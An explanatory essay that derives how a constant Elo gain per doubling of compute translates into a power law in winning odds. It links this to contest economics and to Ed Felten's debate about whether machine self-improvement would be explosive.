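# What a constant Elo gain per doubling of compute implies about AI power

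## Elo ratings, odds and the disagreement about AI power

The Elo rating system measures skill in competitive games. Arpad Elo, a physicist at Marquette University in Wisconsin and a strong chess player, designed it around 1960 for the United States Chess Federation, and later described it at length in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970. It has since spread to other games and sports, and to contests between computer programs. In many games, a program gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles. Some people read this as a sign of diminishing returns, which would limit how powerful artificial intelligence (AI) can become. Others disagree, and much of the dispute is about what a rating point means.

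### From rating points to odds

The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any predictions. As Elo put it, "It is only differences on the scale that have real significance".

What a difference predicts is the expected score: the average number of points per game a player takes from an opponent, when a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

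expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The American federation still uses this expression for most of its players, as Glickman and Doan (2025) explain in *The US Chess Rating system*. Two players with equal ratings have d = 0, so each has an expected score of one half. If one player leads by 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.562, so that player's expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.64, which is 64 points in every 100 games.

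Federations calculate ratings by comparing predictions with results. After a tournament, a player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected scores. Under FIDE's current regulations (2023), K is 10 for players who have reached 2400 and 40 for newcomers. A player with a K of 10 who wins a game with an expected score of 0.64 gains 3.6 points. A player whose rating is too low tends to score more than expected, so the rating rises until the predictions match the results.

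The formula gets simpler if one switches from scores to odds. Odds here are the expected score divided by one minus the expected score, so a score of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. Putting the Elo formula into that definition makes nearly everything cancel:

odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and smaller leads are roots of ten.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
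| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |

The 400 in the Elo formula comes from chess history. American players already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and the formula kept that convention, according to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). A lead of one class was meant to give a score of about 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Those exact odds require a lead of about 191 points. A 200-point lead gives odds of √10 to 1, or about 3.16 to 1, which is a score of 76%. That was close enough to keep the round number.

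Draws complicate the conversion of Elo ratings into odds. An expected score of 0.75 could mean three wins for every loss, or wins in half the games and draws in the other half. The Elo formula does not distinguish these cases, so "odds of 3 to 1" always refers to the split of points. The difference is large in top-level chess, where draws are common. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that draws make up 35% to 55% of games between equally rated strong humans, and 46% to 84% of games between equally rated chess engines (chess-playing programs) of superhuman strength.

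The other complication is the shape of the curve. Elo first assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around an average. FIDE still publishes his table from that version, in which a 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.92. The formula above, which statisticians call the logistic curve, gives 0.91. That small difference in score changes the odds from 10 to 1 under the logistic curve to 12 to 1 under the bell curve. At 600 points, Elo's own comparison gives odds of about 31 to 1 for the logistic curve and about 58 to 1 for the bell curve. The rule that 400 points always multiply the odds by ten is therefore specific to the logistic curve. In his second edition, Elo allowed that the logistic curve may describe large differences better.

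### Playing strength, and why odds multiply

The same model has an older form. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each competitor a single positive number, called playing strength in games. A player's expected score is their own strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. A player with strength 3 therefore has an expected score of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 against a player with strength 1. The odds are 3 to 1, the ratio of their strengths.

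Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, gives the link to Elo in one line:

rating = 400 × log10(strength)

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise ten to get it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If A has ten times B's strength, A's rating is 400 points higher, whatever B's rating is. Each 400-point gain therefore multiplies a player's strength, and their odds against any fixed opponent, by ten.

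Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. Suppose A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 points above C. A's odds against B are 3.16 to 1, as are B's against C, so A's odds against C are 3.16 × 3.16 ≈ 10 to 1. The 400-point gap between A and C corresponds to the same odds, even if they have never played each other.

Each 200-point step along the same chain multiplies A's odds by the same factor but adds less to A's expected score, because the score cannot go above 1. The first step raises the score from 0.50 to 0.76, a gain of 26 percentage points. The second raises it to 0.91, a gain of 15. A third would bring the odds to about 32 to 1 but raise the score only to 0.97.

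Elo considered publishing strengths instead of ratings. If a novice rated 1000 has a strength of 1, an expert rated 2000 has a strength of 316, and a world champion rated 2700 has a strength of 17,780. He thought most chess players would not find the comparison flattering. Ratings and strengths contain the same information, but he likened ratings to degrees Celsius and strengths to weights. Differences between ratings are meaningful but their ratios are not, so a champion at 2700 is not 2.7 times as good as a novice at 1000. Ratios between strengths are meaningful, as they are for weights. The figure of 17,780 still calls for some caution, because it comes from multiplying the odds along a chain of much closer matches. Direct play could hardly confirm it, since one would need tens of thousands of games to see a handful of upsets.

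All such chains rely on a single ranking of skill from weakest to strongest. Games like rock-paper-scissors have no such ranking, because each choice beats one rival and loses to the other.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that the formula requires more than a consistent ranking. The odds must also multiply correctly along every chain of players, and a game can have a consistent ranking without this. Suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. The ranking is A, then B, then C, but multiplying the odds along the chain predicts that A scores about 96% against C, not 55%. Ratings fitted to these results even put B above A, because B collects more points overall by beating C so often.

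Real games break the assumption to some degree. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations among Go programs and in records of human chess, the game Elo had in mind. In chess, these violations seem to matter little in practice. Berg compared the formula's predictions with about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated 2000 or more and judged it largely accurate. The biggest error came from ignoring the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points. Weaker humans also did slightly better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between engines, it was the stronger engine that did better than predicted, so a large rating lead may be worth a little more for machines than the formula implies.

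### Compute and the log-linear curve

Compute is the number of elementary calculations, mostly additions and multiplications, used to train and run an AI system. During training, a program improves by playing millions of games or by processing large amounts of text. A chess engine that searches for two minutes per move instead of one, on the same machine, uses twice as much compute to run.

Compute varies so widely that people usually count it in doublings. Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

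Take an invented program with a rating of 2000 when it runs on one unit of compute, and let every doubling add 60 points. (The 60 is made up; measured gains differ from game to game.)

| Compute | Extra compute for the latest doubling | Rating | Odds against the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2000 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2060 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2120 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2180 | 2.8 to 1 |
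| 32 | 16 | 2300 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 2600 | 32 to 1 |

On ordinary graph paper, the rating rises steeply at first and then seems to flatten out. The first 300 points take 31 extra units of compute, and the next 300 take 992. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, where 1, 2, 4 and 8 are equally spaced, the same numbers fall on a straight line. A curve like this, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, is called log-linear.

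Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found lines of this sort for programs that taught themselves the board game Hex, and Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found them for Connect Four and Pentago. In all three games the line held only until the programs came close to perfect play. Neumann and Gros also explain that if each doubling of compute adds a constant to the rating, it multiplies playing strength by a constant, because the rating is a logarithm of the strength. In the invented example that second constant is about 1.4.

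### The disagreement

One side looks at the compute and rating columns and sees that each further 60 points requires doubling the compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports the same pattern of exponential inputs for linear gains well beyond games, in fields such as weather prediction and oil exploration. On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used a graph of chess ratings to argue for sharply diminishing returns. The other side looks at the last column, where the odds multiply by the same factor at every doubling. Felten reports in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that some of his readers objected that a steady climb in Elo is really an exponential improvement in quality.

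## Theory: what a given edge costs when each doubling adds the same rating

Felten and his readers were looking at the same curve, so drawing it more carefully would not settle their argument. It might help to calculate how much more compute than its rival one side needs for a given advantage. The straight line on the logarithmic chart is enough for this calculation, provided the two rivals run the same program and differ only in compute.

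### The compute exponent

Let k be the number of Elo points that each doubling of compute adds. By the formula that turns rating leads into odds, a single doubling multiplies the odds by 10^(k/400). It is convenient to write this multiplier as a power of two:

2^a = 10^(k/400)

Now give one side n doublings more compute than its rival, which is 2^n times as much. Its odds are the multiplier applied n times, or (2^a)^n. The order of the exponents makes no difference, so this is the same number as (2^n)^a, and 2^n is just the compute ratio. Therefore

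odds = (own compute / rival's compute)^a

To get a from k, take base-10 logarithms of both sides of the first equation. The logarithm of 2 is 0.30103, so a × 0.30103 = k/400, or

a = k / 120.4

This a is the compute exponent. For the invented program that gained 60 points per doubling, a is nearly 0.5, so its odds grow roughly as the square root of its compute. Ten doublings multiply compute by 1,024, and the square root of 1,024 is 32, which matches the odds of 32 to 1 that the program reached.

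A power law is a relation in which one quantity grows as a fixed power of another. Neumann and Gros give the same derivation and remark that researchers had sometimes missed power laws in game-playing programs because they measured performance in Elo.

### The price of an edge

Running the formulas backwards gives the compute ratio that a side needs:

ratio for a lead of d points = 2^(d/k)

ratio for odds of W to 1 = W^(1/a)

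Both expressions give the compute needed for the same lead, but the first is exponential in d, while the second is only a power law in W. If k = 120, a lead of 120 points takes twice the rival's compute, 240 points takes four times, and 1,200 points takes 1,024 times. A 1,200-point lead means odds of 1,000 to 1, so needing about 1,000 times the compute seems much less extreme than the exponential in d suggests.

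The next table gives the price at three different slopes, in multiples of the rival's compute.

| Odds wanted | k = 73 (a ≈ 0.6) | k = 120 (a ≈ 1) | k = 150 (a ≈ 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 to 1 | 45 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 100 to 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 40 |

Raising the slope k from 73 to 150 points per doubling cuts the compute advantage needed for 100-to-1 odds by a factor of about fifty. Both slopes are realistic for board games. Jones measured about 150 points per doubling in Hex, and the exponent of 0.55 that Neumann and Gros fitted to Connect Four and Pentago corresponds to a slope slightly below the 73 in the left-hand column.

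The bottom row is less reliable than the top one because it assumes that odds multiply correctly across a wide range of ratings. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites an analysis of matches between about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley-Terry model fitted the results poorly.

### Why an exponent of 1 is the dividing line

When a is exactly 1, the odds equal the compute ratio, so each side's expected score equals its share of the total compute. A side with 80% of the compute takes 80% of the points. With k = 150 it would take about 85%, and with k = 73 about 70%.

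Odds grow faster than compute when the exponent is above 1 and more slowly when it is below 1. A player with ten times its rival's compute has odds of about 18 to 1 at k = 150 but only 4 to 1 at k = 73. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls exponents of 1 or more "rich-rewarding" and those below 1 "poor-rewarding."

The exponent also determines how much compute a small improvement takes. Suppose a side already has odds of 10 to 1 and wants 11 to 1. At an exponent of 1, it needs extra compute equal to the rival's whole stock, the same amount it needed to go from even odds to 2 to 1. At k = 73 it needs between seven and eight times the rival's stock, and at k = 150 about half of it. Measured in odds, returns to compute therefore diminish at k = 73 and increase at k = 150, although each doubling adds a constant number of Elo points in both cases.

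### Odds have no limit, but scores do

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry strength "mighty", because it can rise indefinitely against a fixed opponent, and the win rate "meek", because it cannot. No exponent changes this. Putting the odds formula back into scores gives the following:

| Compute ratio | Expected score, k = 73 | k = 120 | k = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
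| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.9998 |

As with equal steps in rating, each further factor of ten adds less to the score than the last. A little calculus gives the general rule. If p is a side's expected score, then 1% more compute raises that score by about

a × p × (1 − p) percentage points

Extra compute raises a side's chance of winning most in a close contest, because p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals one quarter. With a = 1, an extra 1% of compute adds 0.25 percentage points when the rivals are equal, 0.08 points for a side that already has odds of 10 to 1 in its favor, and 0.01 points at 100 to 1. The rule is symmetric, so a side that is behind by the same odds gains the same amount.

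That rule concerns percentage increases in compute. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989) asked what happens when one side adds resources unit by unit while its rival's stay the same. If the exponent a is 1 or less, each unit adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If a is above 1, returns increase until the chance of winning reaches (a − 1)/2a, then diminish. For a = 1.25, the turning point is a 10% chance of winning, which a side reaches with about 17% of its rival's compute. However high the exponent, the turning point comes before the two sides are equal.

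So "diminishing returns" fairly describes the chance of winning a single contest, at any slope anyone is likely to measure, but it describes the chance of losing less well. At a = 1, going from 100 to 1,000 times the rival's compute cuts the expected share of points lost from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Whether that is worth ten times the money depends on how bad a loss is and how many contests there are.

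### Only the ratio to the rival counts

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' compute. If chips get cheaper and both sides buy twice as much compute, each gains k points against its own earlier version, but the odds between them don't change.

To keep its lead, a side must therefore increase its compute by the same factor as its rival. Suppose A has 200 units of compute and B has 100, and the exponent is 1, so A's odds of winning are 2 to 1. If each buys another 800 units, A is still 100 units ahead, with 1,000 to B's 900, but its odds have fallen to about 1.1 to 1. To keep its odds at 2 to 1, A would have had to buy 1,600 units when B bought 800.

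A lead widens slowly when both sides are growing quickly. If B triples its compute every year and A quadruples its own, the ratio between them rises by a third each year. If they start level and the exponent is again 1, A would need eight years to reach odds of 10 to 1. By then its compute would have grown about 65,000-fold.

This applies when both rivals can buy compute. A human chess player does not improve when chips get cheaper, so each doubling raises the machine's rating relative to the human's by the full amount. The same is true against any other fixed opponent or obstacle.

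One side may use its compute better than the other. If its algorithms need half as much compute for the same quality of play, the odds formula still works if we count that side's compute double. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) gives a general version of the formula with a separate weight for each contestant. These weights multiply the odds by a constant factor, and doubling both sides' compute still leaves the odds unchanged.

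A head start is different, because it is added to a contestant's effort instead of multiplying it. In an example from Yu (2025), *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, three contestants put in efforts of 2, 1 and 0, and each also gets one free lottery ticket, so they hold 3, 2 and 1 tickets. The first wins half the time. If everyone's effort doubles, they hold 5, 3 and 1 tickets, and the first contestant's chance rises to 5/9. The free tickets help the contestants who make less effort, but they matter less as everyone's effort grows. If rivals in AI have advantages unrelated to compute, such as loyal customers or legal protection, then cheaper compute for everyone could shift the odds towards whoever has more of it.

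### A model with random numbers

So far the formula only restates a pattern in ratings. A reason why compute should turn into odds this way would make it more convincing. Jones describes a toy model that provides one, and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with pointing it out. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins.

Say one player draws 20 numbers and the other 10. All 30 come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Twenty of them belong to the first player, who therefore wins two times in three. In general,

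chance of winning = own draws / all draws

and the odds are the ratio of the draws. This is the odds formula with an exponent of 1, or 120.4 Elo points per doubling. The source of the numbers makes no difference, as long as ties are negligible.

The model also shows how both sides of the dispute can be right. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 10 draws averages 0.909, the best of 20 averages 0.952, and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999. The best number barely rises after that, but each doubling of the draws still doubles the odds of beating a fixed rival. Returns therefore diminish very quickly if the reward is the number itself, but if the reward goes to whoever has the higher number, they do not diminish when measured in odds.

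Jones noticed the resemblance because a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. He suggested that each program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the better pick winning, though he allowed that the match could be a coincidence. The match is also loose. Neumann and Gros point out that winning two thirds of games at double the compute corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1, whereas the slope of Jones's line gives about 1.3. With that exponent, the program with more compute would win about 71% of the time.

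The model gives other exponents if the number of independent draws grows as compute to the power a, because the odds then grow the same way. The exponent would be 0.5 if four times the compute gave only twice as many independent draws, perhaps because most of the new draws repeated old ones. This illustrates how a low exponent could arise, but it is not evidence about how programs work.

### The same formula in economics

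Economists reached the same formula by studying rent-seeking, in which people spend money to obtain a prize that someone else hands out, such as a favourable government policy. Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of rent-seeking between two rivals uses the odds formula with money or effort in place of compute. Economists now use the term "contest success function" for any rule that turns contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. Jia and colleagues list applications to advertising, lawsuits, wars, election campaigns, sport and patent races.

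The formula's many applications are not evidence that wars or lawsuits really follow it. It is probably popular partly because it is easy to work with, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger argument for it is that Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived it from a few general conditions. More effort must always help, and equal efforts must give equal chances. The odds between two contestants must not depend on what any third contestant does. Multiplying everyone's effort by the same number must leave all the chances unchanged.

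These conditions lead to a power law because they require the odds to multiply when effort ratios multiply. The condition about third parties means that each contestant has a strength that depends only on their own effort, and that the odds are the ratio of the strengths, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The last condition means that the odds depend only on the ratio of the efforts. If three contestants have efforts of 1, 2 and 6, the odds of the third against the first (a ratio of 6) must equal the odds of the third against the second (a ratio of 3) times the odds of the second against the first (a ratio of 2). The same holds for every other pair of ratios, and the only increasing functions with this property are powers. Yu adds that the full proof needs at least three contestants, since there are counterexamples with two.

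If Elo ratings correctly predict results and only the ratio of compute matters, then a plot of rating against the logarithm of compute must be a straight line. A bend in the line means one of these assumptions has failed. Near perfect play, the ratio of compute is no longer all that matters, because a program that plays almost perfectly has little left to gain from further doublings.

The exponent can also be read as a measure of how little luck matters. Jia and colleagues describe a derivation in which each contestant's performance is their effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. For a suitable distribution of the random factor, this gives the odds formula. As the exponent approaches 0, the contest becomes a lottery that ignores effort, and as it grows without limit, the side that makes more effort always wins, however small the difference. On this reading,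 doubling one's compute in a game with a low exponent adds little compared with the noise in the results.

### Research tournaments and patent races

Economists have also shown that some contests over new technology reduce to the same formula. Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, modelled a tournament in which a sponsor pays a prize for the best innovation. Each firm chooses how much research to pay for, and each unit of research yields an innovation of random quality, like a draw in the random-number game. If F(x) is the chance that one draw is worse than x, then F(x)^z is the chance that all z of a firm's draws are worse than x. Summing over all possible values of the winning innovation gives a firm's chance of winning as its own research divided by the total.

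Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe extended this result in 2003, and Jia and colleagues set out the conditions. In Baye and Hoppe's innovation game, firms pay for separate trials, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. This game is equivalent to a Tullock contest with an exponent of 1, except that the number of trials must be a whole number and the value of the prize can depend on how much research all the firms do.

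In their patent race, the first firm to finish wins the prize. Research spending raises a firm's chance of success at each moment, and a firm with twice its rival's success rate is twice as likely as the rival to finish first. If that rate is proportional to spending raised to the power a, the race becomes a Tullock contest with exponent a. The proof requires that a be at most 1, that the prize not be too large, and that firms discount the future very little.

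These proofs make the odds formula plausible for research as well as for board games, but they require independent draws from the same distribution. If firms learn from each other's failures, or if one firm starts with better ideas, the equivalence no longer holds.

Hirshleifer also thought that economists had overlooked an alternative, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of the ratio. The chance of winning is then a logistic curve, the same shape that Elo ratings use. If each doubling of compute adds the same rating, a game follows the difference version in rating points and the ratio version in compute. The two versions give different results when the difference is measured in raw resources. A side with 20 units against 10 would then have much better odds than a side with 2 against 1, so growth by the same factor on both sides would favour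 the leader.

Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio version suits combat on an open battlefield with full information. He thought the difference version fits better where the losing side has places of refuge, information is poor and the winner gets tired, so that the loser need not lose everything. Most struggles for power seem closer to the second case, although Hirshleifer based this distinction on judgement, not measurement.

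*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the difference version to dates in a model of competition between AI companies. In that model, a company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three are level. The one-year lead therefore gives it odds of about 2.4 to 1 against each rival. If the companies' compute grew at the same steady rate, a year's head start would be a constant ratio of compute, and the model would be equivalent to the ratio version.

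### What equal rivals spend

The formula gives the cost of an edge but doesn't show whether it is worth buying. To work that out, suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend on compute without knowing the other's choice, and neither recovers what it spends.

The answer follows from the rule for an extra 1% of compute. That 1% raises a side's chance of winning by a × p × (1 − p) percentage points, which is worth a × p × (1 − p) × V/100. It costs 1% of what the side already spends. Spending more pays as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so a side stops when the two are equal:

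spending = a × V × p × (1 − p)

Two equal rivals each have p = 0.5, so each spends aV/4. With an exponent of 1, each spends a quarter of the prize, and together they spend half of it. Both spend more when compute matters more to the result: about 15% of the prize each with k = 73, and about 31% each with k = 150.

Spending cannot keep rising with a indefinitely, because each side expects to win V/2 and spends aV/4, so its expected profit falls to zero when a reaches 2. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) confirms that spending aV/4 is the equilibrium up to that point, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own spending alone. Above 2, no fixed amount is an equilibrium, but there is one in which the rivals choose their spending at random and together spend the whole prize on average. In Ewerhart's calculation for an exponent a of 2.5, each side spends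 about 56% of the prize nearly nine times in ten, and much less the rest of the time.

In the equilibrium for lower exponents, neither side gains an edge from its spending. Each wins half the time, as it would if both had spent a tenth as much. But neither can raise its average profit by spending more or less on its own. Suppose the prize is 100 and the exponent is 1, so that each side spends 25 and comes out 25 ahead on average. If one side doubles its spending to 50, it wins two thirds of the time, but its average profit falls to about 17.

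In Fullerton and McAfee's tournament, cheaper compute does not help two firms with equal costs. Each spends a quarter of the prize, whatever a unit of research costs. If that cost halves, both firms buy twice as much research, spend the same amount as before and have the same chance of winning.

### How one side gets ahead

An edge has to come from some difference between the rivals, such as cost. If one of Fullerton and McAfee's firms pays half as much per unit of research as the other, both spend 22% of the prize, but the lower-cost firm gets twice as much research and has 2 to 1 odds of winning. With three firms, the one with the highest unit cost does no research if that cost is at least as high as the other two firms' unit costs combined.

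One side may also care more about winning, or have more to gain. By the same reasoning as before, each side spends in proportion to the value it puts on the prize. With an exponent of 1, a side that values the prize four times as highly spends four times as much and wins 80% of the time.

A large edge is usually not worth buying against a rival with a large budget, because every price in the cost table is a multiple of the rival's budget. Suppose the prize is still 100 and the exponent is still 1. Against a rival that can afford only 1 unit, the best choice is to spend 9, which gives a 90% chance of winning for less than a tenth of the prize. Against a rival that spends 25, the same 90% chance would cost 225, more than twice what the prize is worth.

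In the ratio version, even a badly outmatched side spends something if it can, because it would otherwise lose the whole prize. Hirshleifer saw this as a serious flaw, because in reality some rivals leave each other in peace and some give in without a fight. His difference version allows both. In one of his examples, two sides each value the prize at 100, and neither spends anything. When one side's valuation rises to 400, it spends about 66 and takes 93% of the prize, while the other still spends nothing and keeps 7%.

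## The sceptical argument from chess ratings and the reply that ratings are logarithms of odds

In his dispute with his readers, Felten used chess to examine whether machines that design better machines would improve at a runaway pace. Chess has an unusually long record of how skill responds to extra computing power.

### The argument from chess

The idea of a runaway goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Many people now call this event the Singularity. Felten set out his doubts about it in January 2018, in a series of posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

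Felten's main post for Princeton CITP showed a graph of computer chess ratings since the 1980s. Computing power had doubled about every 18 months, and algorithms had improved at a similar exponential rate, yet the ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. Felten argued that if designing machines were like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear growth in its skill as a designer, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

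"We can't know for sure", he wrote, but his background in complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require) made him find this very plausible. He thought believers in the Singularity had to explain why machine design would be different. This modest version of the argument is hard to dismiss, because Good had called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, and one well-documented counterexample is enough to cast doubt on that.

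A broader version of the argument, which circulated in online debates about AI around 2010, treats the chess pattern as a general law in which each doubling of resources brings the same increase in capability. Go programs followed the pattern once programmers found a search method that could use faster machines. A programmer can write a noticeably better program in two years than in one, but adding a single day to a year makes no noticeable difference. Engineers have used each generation of computers to help design the next, and growth has been steadily exponential, with no runaway.

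The human brain is an awkward case for this law. It roughly tripled in size over five or six million years, while our ancestors went from occupying a small niche to dominating the planet. Defenders of the law reply that apes already had excellent brains that lacked only symbolic thought, and that AI has no such gap left to fill. It is hard to see how anyone could know this about AI in advance.

The law is also ambiguous, because "the same increase" could mean the same number of points or the same percentage. Chess ratings grow logarithmically with compute, since each doubling adds the same number of points. In chip design, doublings of effort have gone with doublings of output, which is a power law. Much of the argument about Felten's graph is about this same difference.

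### Elo or ExpElo

Felten's graph climbed by about 50 Elo points a year, or 1,500 points over 30 years. A lead of 1,500 points means odds of about 5,600 to 1, though the number of points looks small beside a millionfold growth in computing power. At 50 points a year, the odds of beating any fixed opponent double about every two years and five months, which is what his readers meant when they called the improvement exponential.

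In a follow-up for Princeton CITP, Felten accepted the arithmetic. He defined a rating called ExpElo, the exponential of an Elo rating, which measures the same playing strength and predicts the same results. Exponentiating turns a linear trend into an exponential one, and taking logarithms does the reverse. Whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the choice of scale.

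Felten picked Elo as the most natural measure of what people mean by intelligence at chess. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. The US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

The history of the scale makes this a weak reason. Elo fitted his ratings to classes that already existed, and he expected most players to dislike ratings given as playing strengths. A federation needs ratings that are convenient for arranging tournaments and awarding titles. The even spacing doesn't favour Elo either. Each class boundary is √10 times the one below it in playing strength, so an ExpElo federation could keep the same classes and print the boundaries as 1, 3.2, 10 and 32.

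Engineers have a similar pair of scales for sound, watts and decibels. A tenfold increase in power adds 10 decibels, however loud the sound already is. Decibels are convenient for describing what a listener hears and watts for working out what the amplifier will cost to run, so engineers can use both without deciding which is the real measure of sound.

Sami Liedes, one of Felten's readers, argued in a comment on the Princeton CITP post that the whole exchange missed the point. Liedes said that players can only be ranked by ability, which makes any numbers attached to them arbitrary, along with the speed at which those numbers grow. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess".

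He probably conceded too much. Game results provide more than a ranking, because they also show how often one player beats another. A ranking is the same whether the stronger player wins 51% of the time or 99%. Where the Elo model fits, these frequencies determine every difference in rating, but Liedes was right that they don't determine what a given difference is worth.

Felten thought that other tasks do have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Another reader doubted even that. If you score 50% on a maths test and a classmate scores 75%, the classmate could be described as 50% smarter or as making half as many mistakes.

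### Choosing a scale by what is at stake

In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, also for Princeton CITP, Felten took a more promising approach and put a value on right and wrong answers. Suppose a right answer is worth R and a wrong one is worth W. The average value of an answer is then

R − error rate × (R − W)

In his model, people's error rate stays the same while the machine's falls exponentially. The machine adds no value until it is more accurate than people. Its value then rises quickly and levels off near R.

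If people get 8% of answers wrong and the machine's error rate halves every year, then one year after matching people the machine gets 4% wrong. That is half of all the improvement over people it can ever make, and a year later it has made three quarters. The total improvement is worth at most 8% of the gap between R and W, which is very little for sorting holiday photos but a lot for diagnosing cancer. Felten acknowledged that the real gains would probably be somewhat larger than in his model, since better answers might make other tasks possible and people might ask for more of them.

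The same approach works for contests. The expected score is the sensible scale if a fixed prize depends on one game, but the chance of losing is a better one if a loss would be a disaster. Neither choice depends on which scale chess federations adopted or which curve looks more impressive.

The approach also creates a problem for Felten's critics. One reader pointed out that people can now copy near-perfect chess machines without limit, and asked why that did not count as an explosion. Felten answered that more of them would make very little difference to human life. Odds of 5,600 to 1 at chess give a program no power over anything except chess games. An exponential curve in ExpElo therefore forecasts AI power no better than a straight line in Elo, unless something valuable depends on winning.

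(Felten also expected the curve to go flat within a few years on either scale, because he thought the best programs were close to perfect play.)

### A machine that improves itself

Relabelling the axis of a graph cannot change the date on which a program first beats the world champion. But Felten also used the logarithm in a rule for predicting future progress, in which a machine's intelligence determines how fast that intelligence grows, and there the choice of scale does change the predicted dates.

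Felten's rule is that intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to log(I). After a long time T, intelligence is then roughly proportional to T log(T). We can check this with I = T log(T), using natural logarithms. Its rate of growth is log(T) + 1, and log(I) is log(T) + log(log(T)). When T is large, log(T) is by far the largest term in both, so their ratio is close to 1. He described this growth as barely more than linear.

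The logarithm comes from the chess curve, with intelligence in the place of compute and design skill in the place of the Elo rating. But one can also read the same curve in playing strength. Each doubling of intelligence then multiplies design skill by 2^a, where a is the compute exponent, so that

growth rate of I is proportional to I^a

Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and is gaining 1 unit a year. Under a logarithmic rule, each doubling of its intelligence adds a fixed amount to that rate, say 1 unit a year, whereas under the power rule each doubling multiplies the rate by about 1.5, 2 or 2.4, depending on the exponent.

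| Growth rule | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 109 | 52,000 |
| Power, a = 0.6 | 37 | 630 |
| Power, a = 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Power, a = 1.25 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

If a is below 1, growth is polynomial, and intelligence eventually rises as T to the power 1/(1 − a), which is T^2.5 for a = 0.6. If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is above 1, growth is explosive. For a = 1.25, the formula gives infinite intelligence after four years, so the rule must fail before then. Playing strength falls into the same three classes because it is a power of I. An exponent of 1 separates slow from explosive growth, just as it separates diminishing from increasing returns in odds.

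Felten could therefore accept his readers' scale and still deny the explosion. A gain of 50 points a year, with computing power doubling every 18 months, is 75 points per doubling, which implies an exponent of about 0.6. This attributes the whole gain to hardware, so the true exponent would be lower if better algorithms contributed. If machine design resembled his chess graph, progress would be polynomial even when measured in playing strength, though far faster than the logarithm implies.

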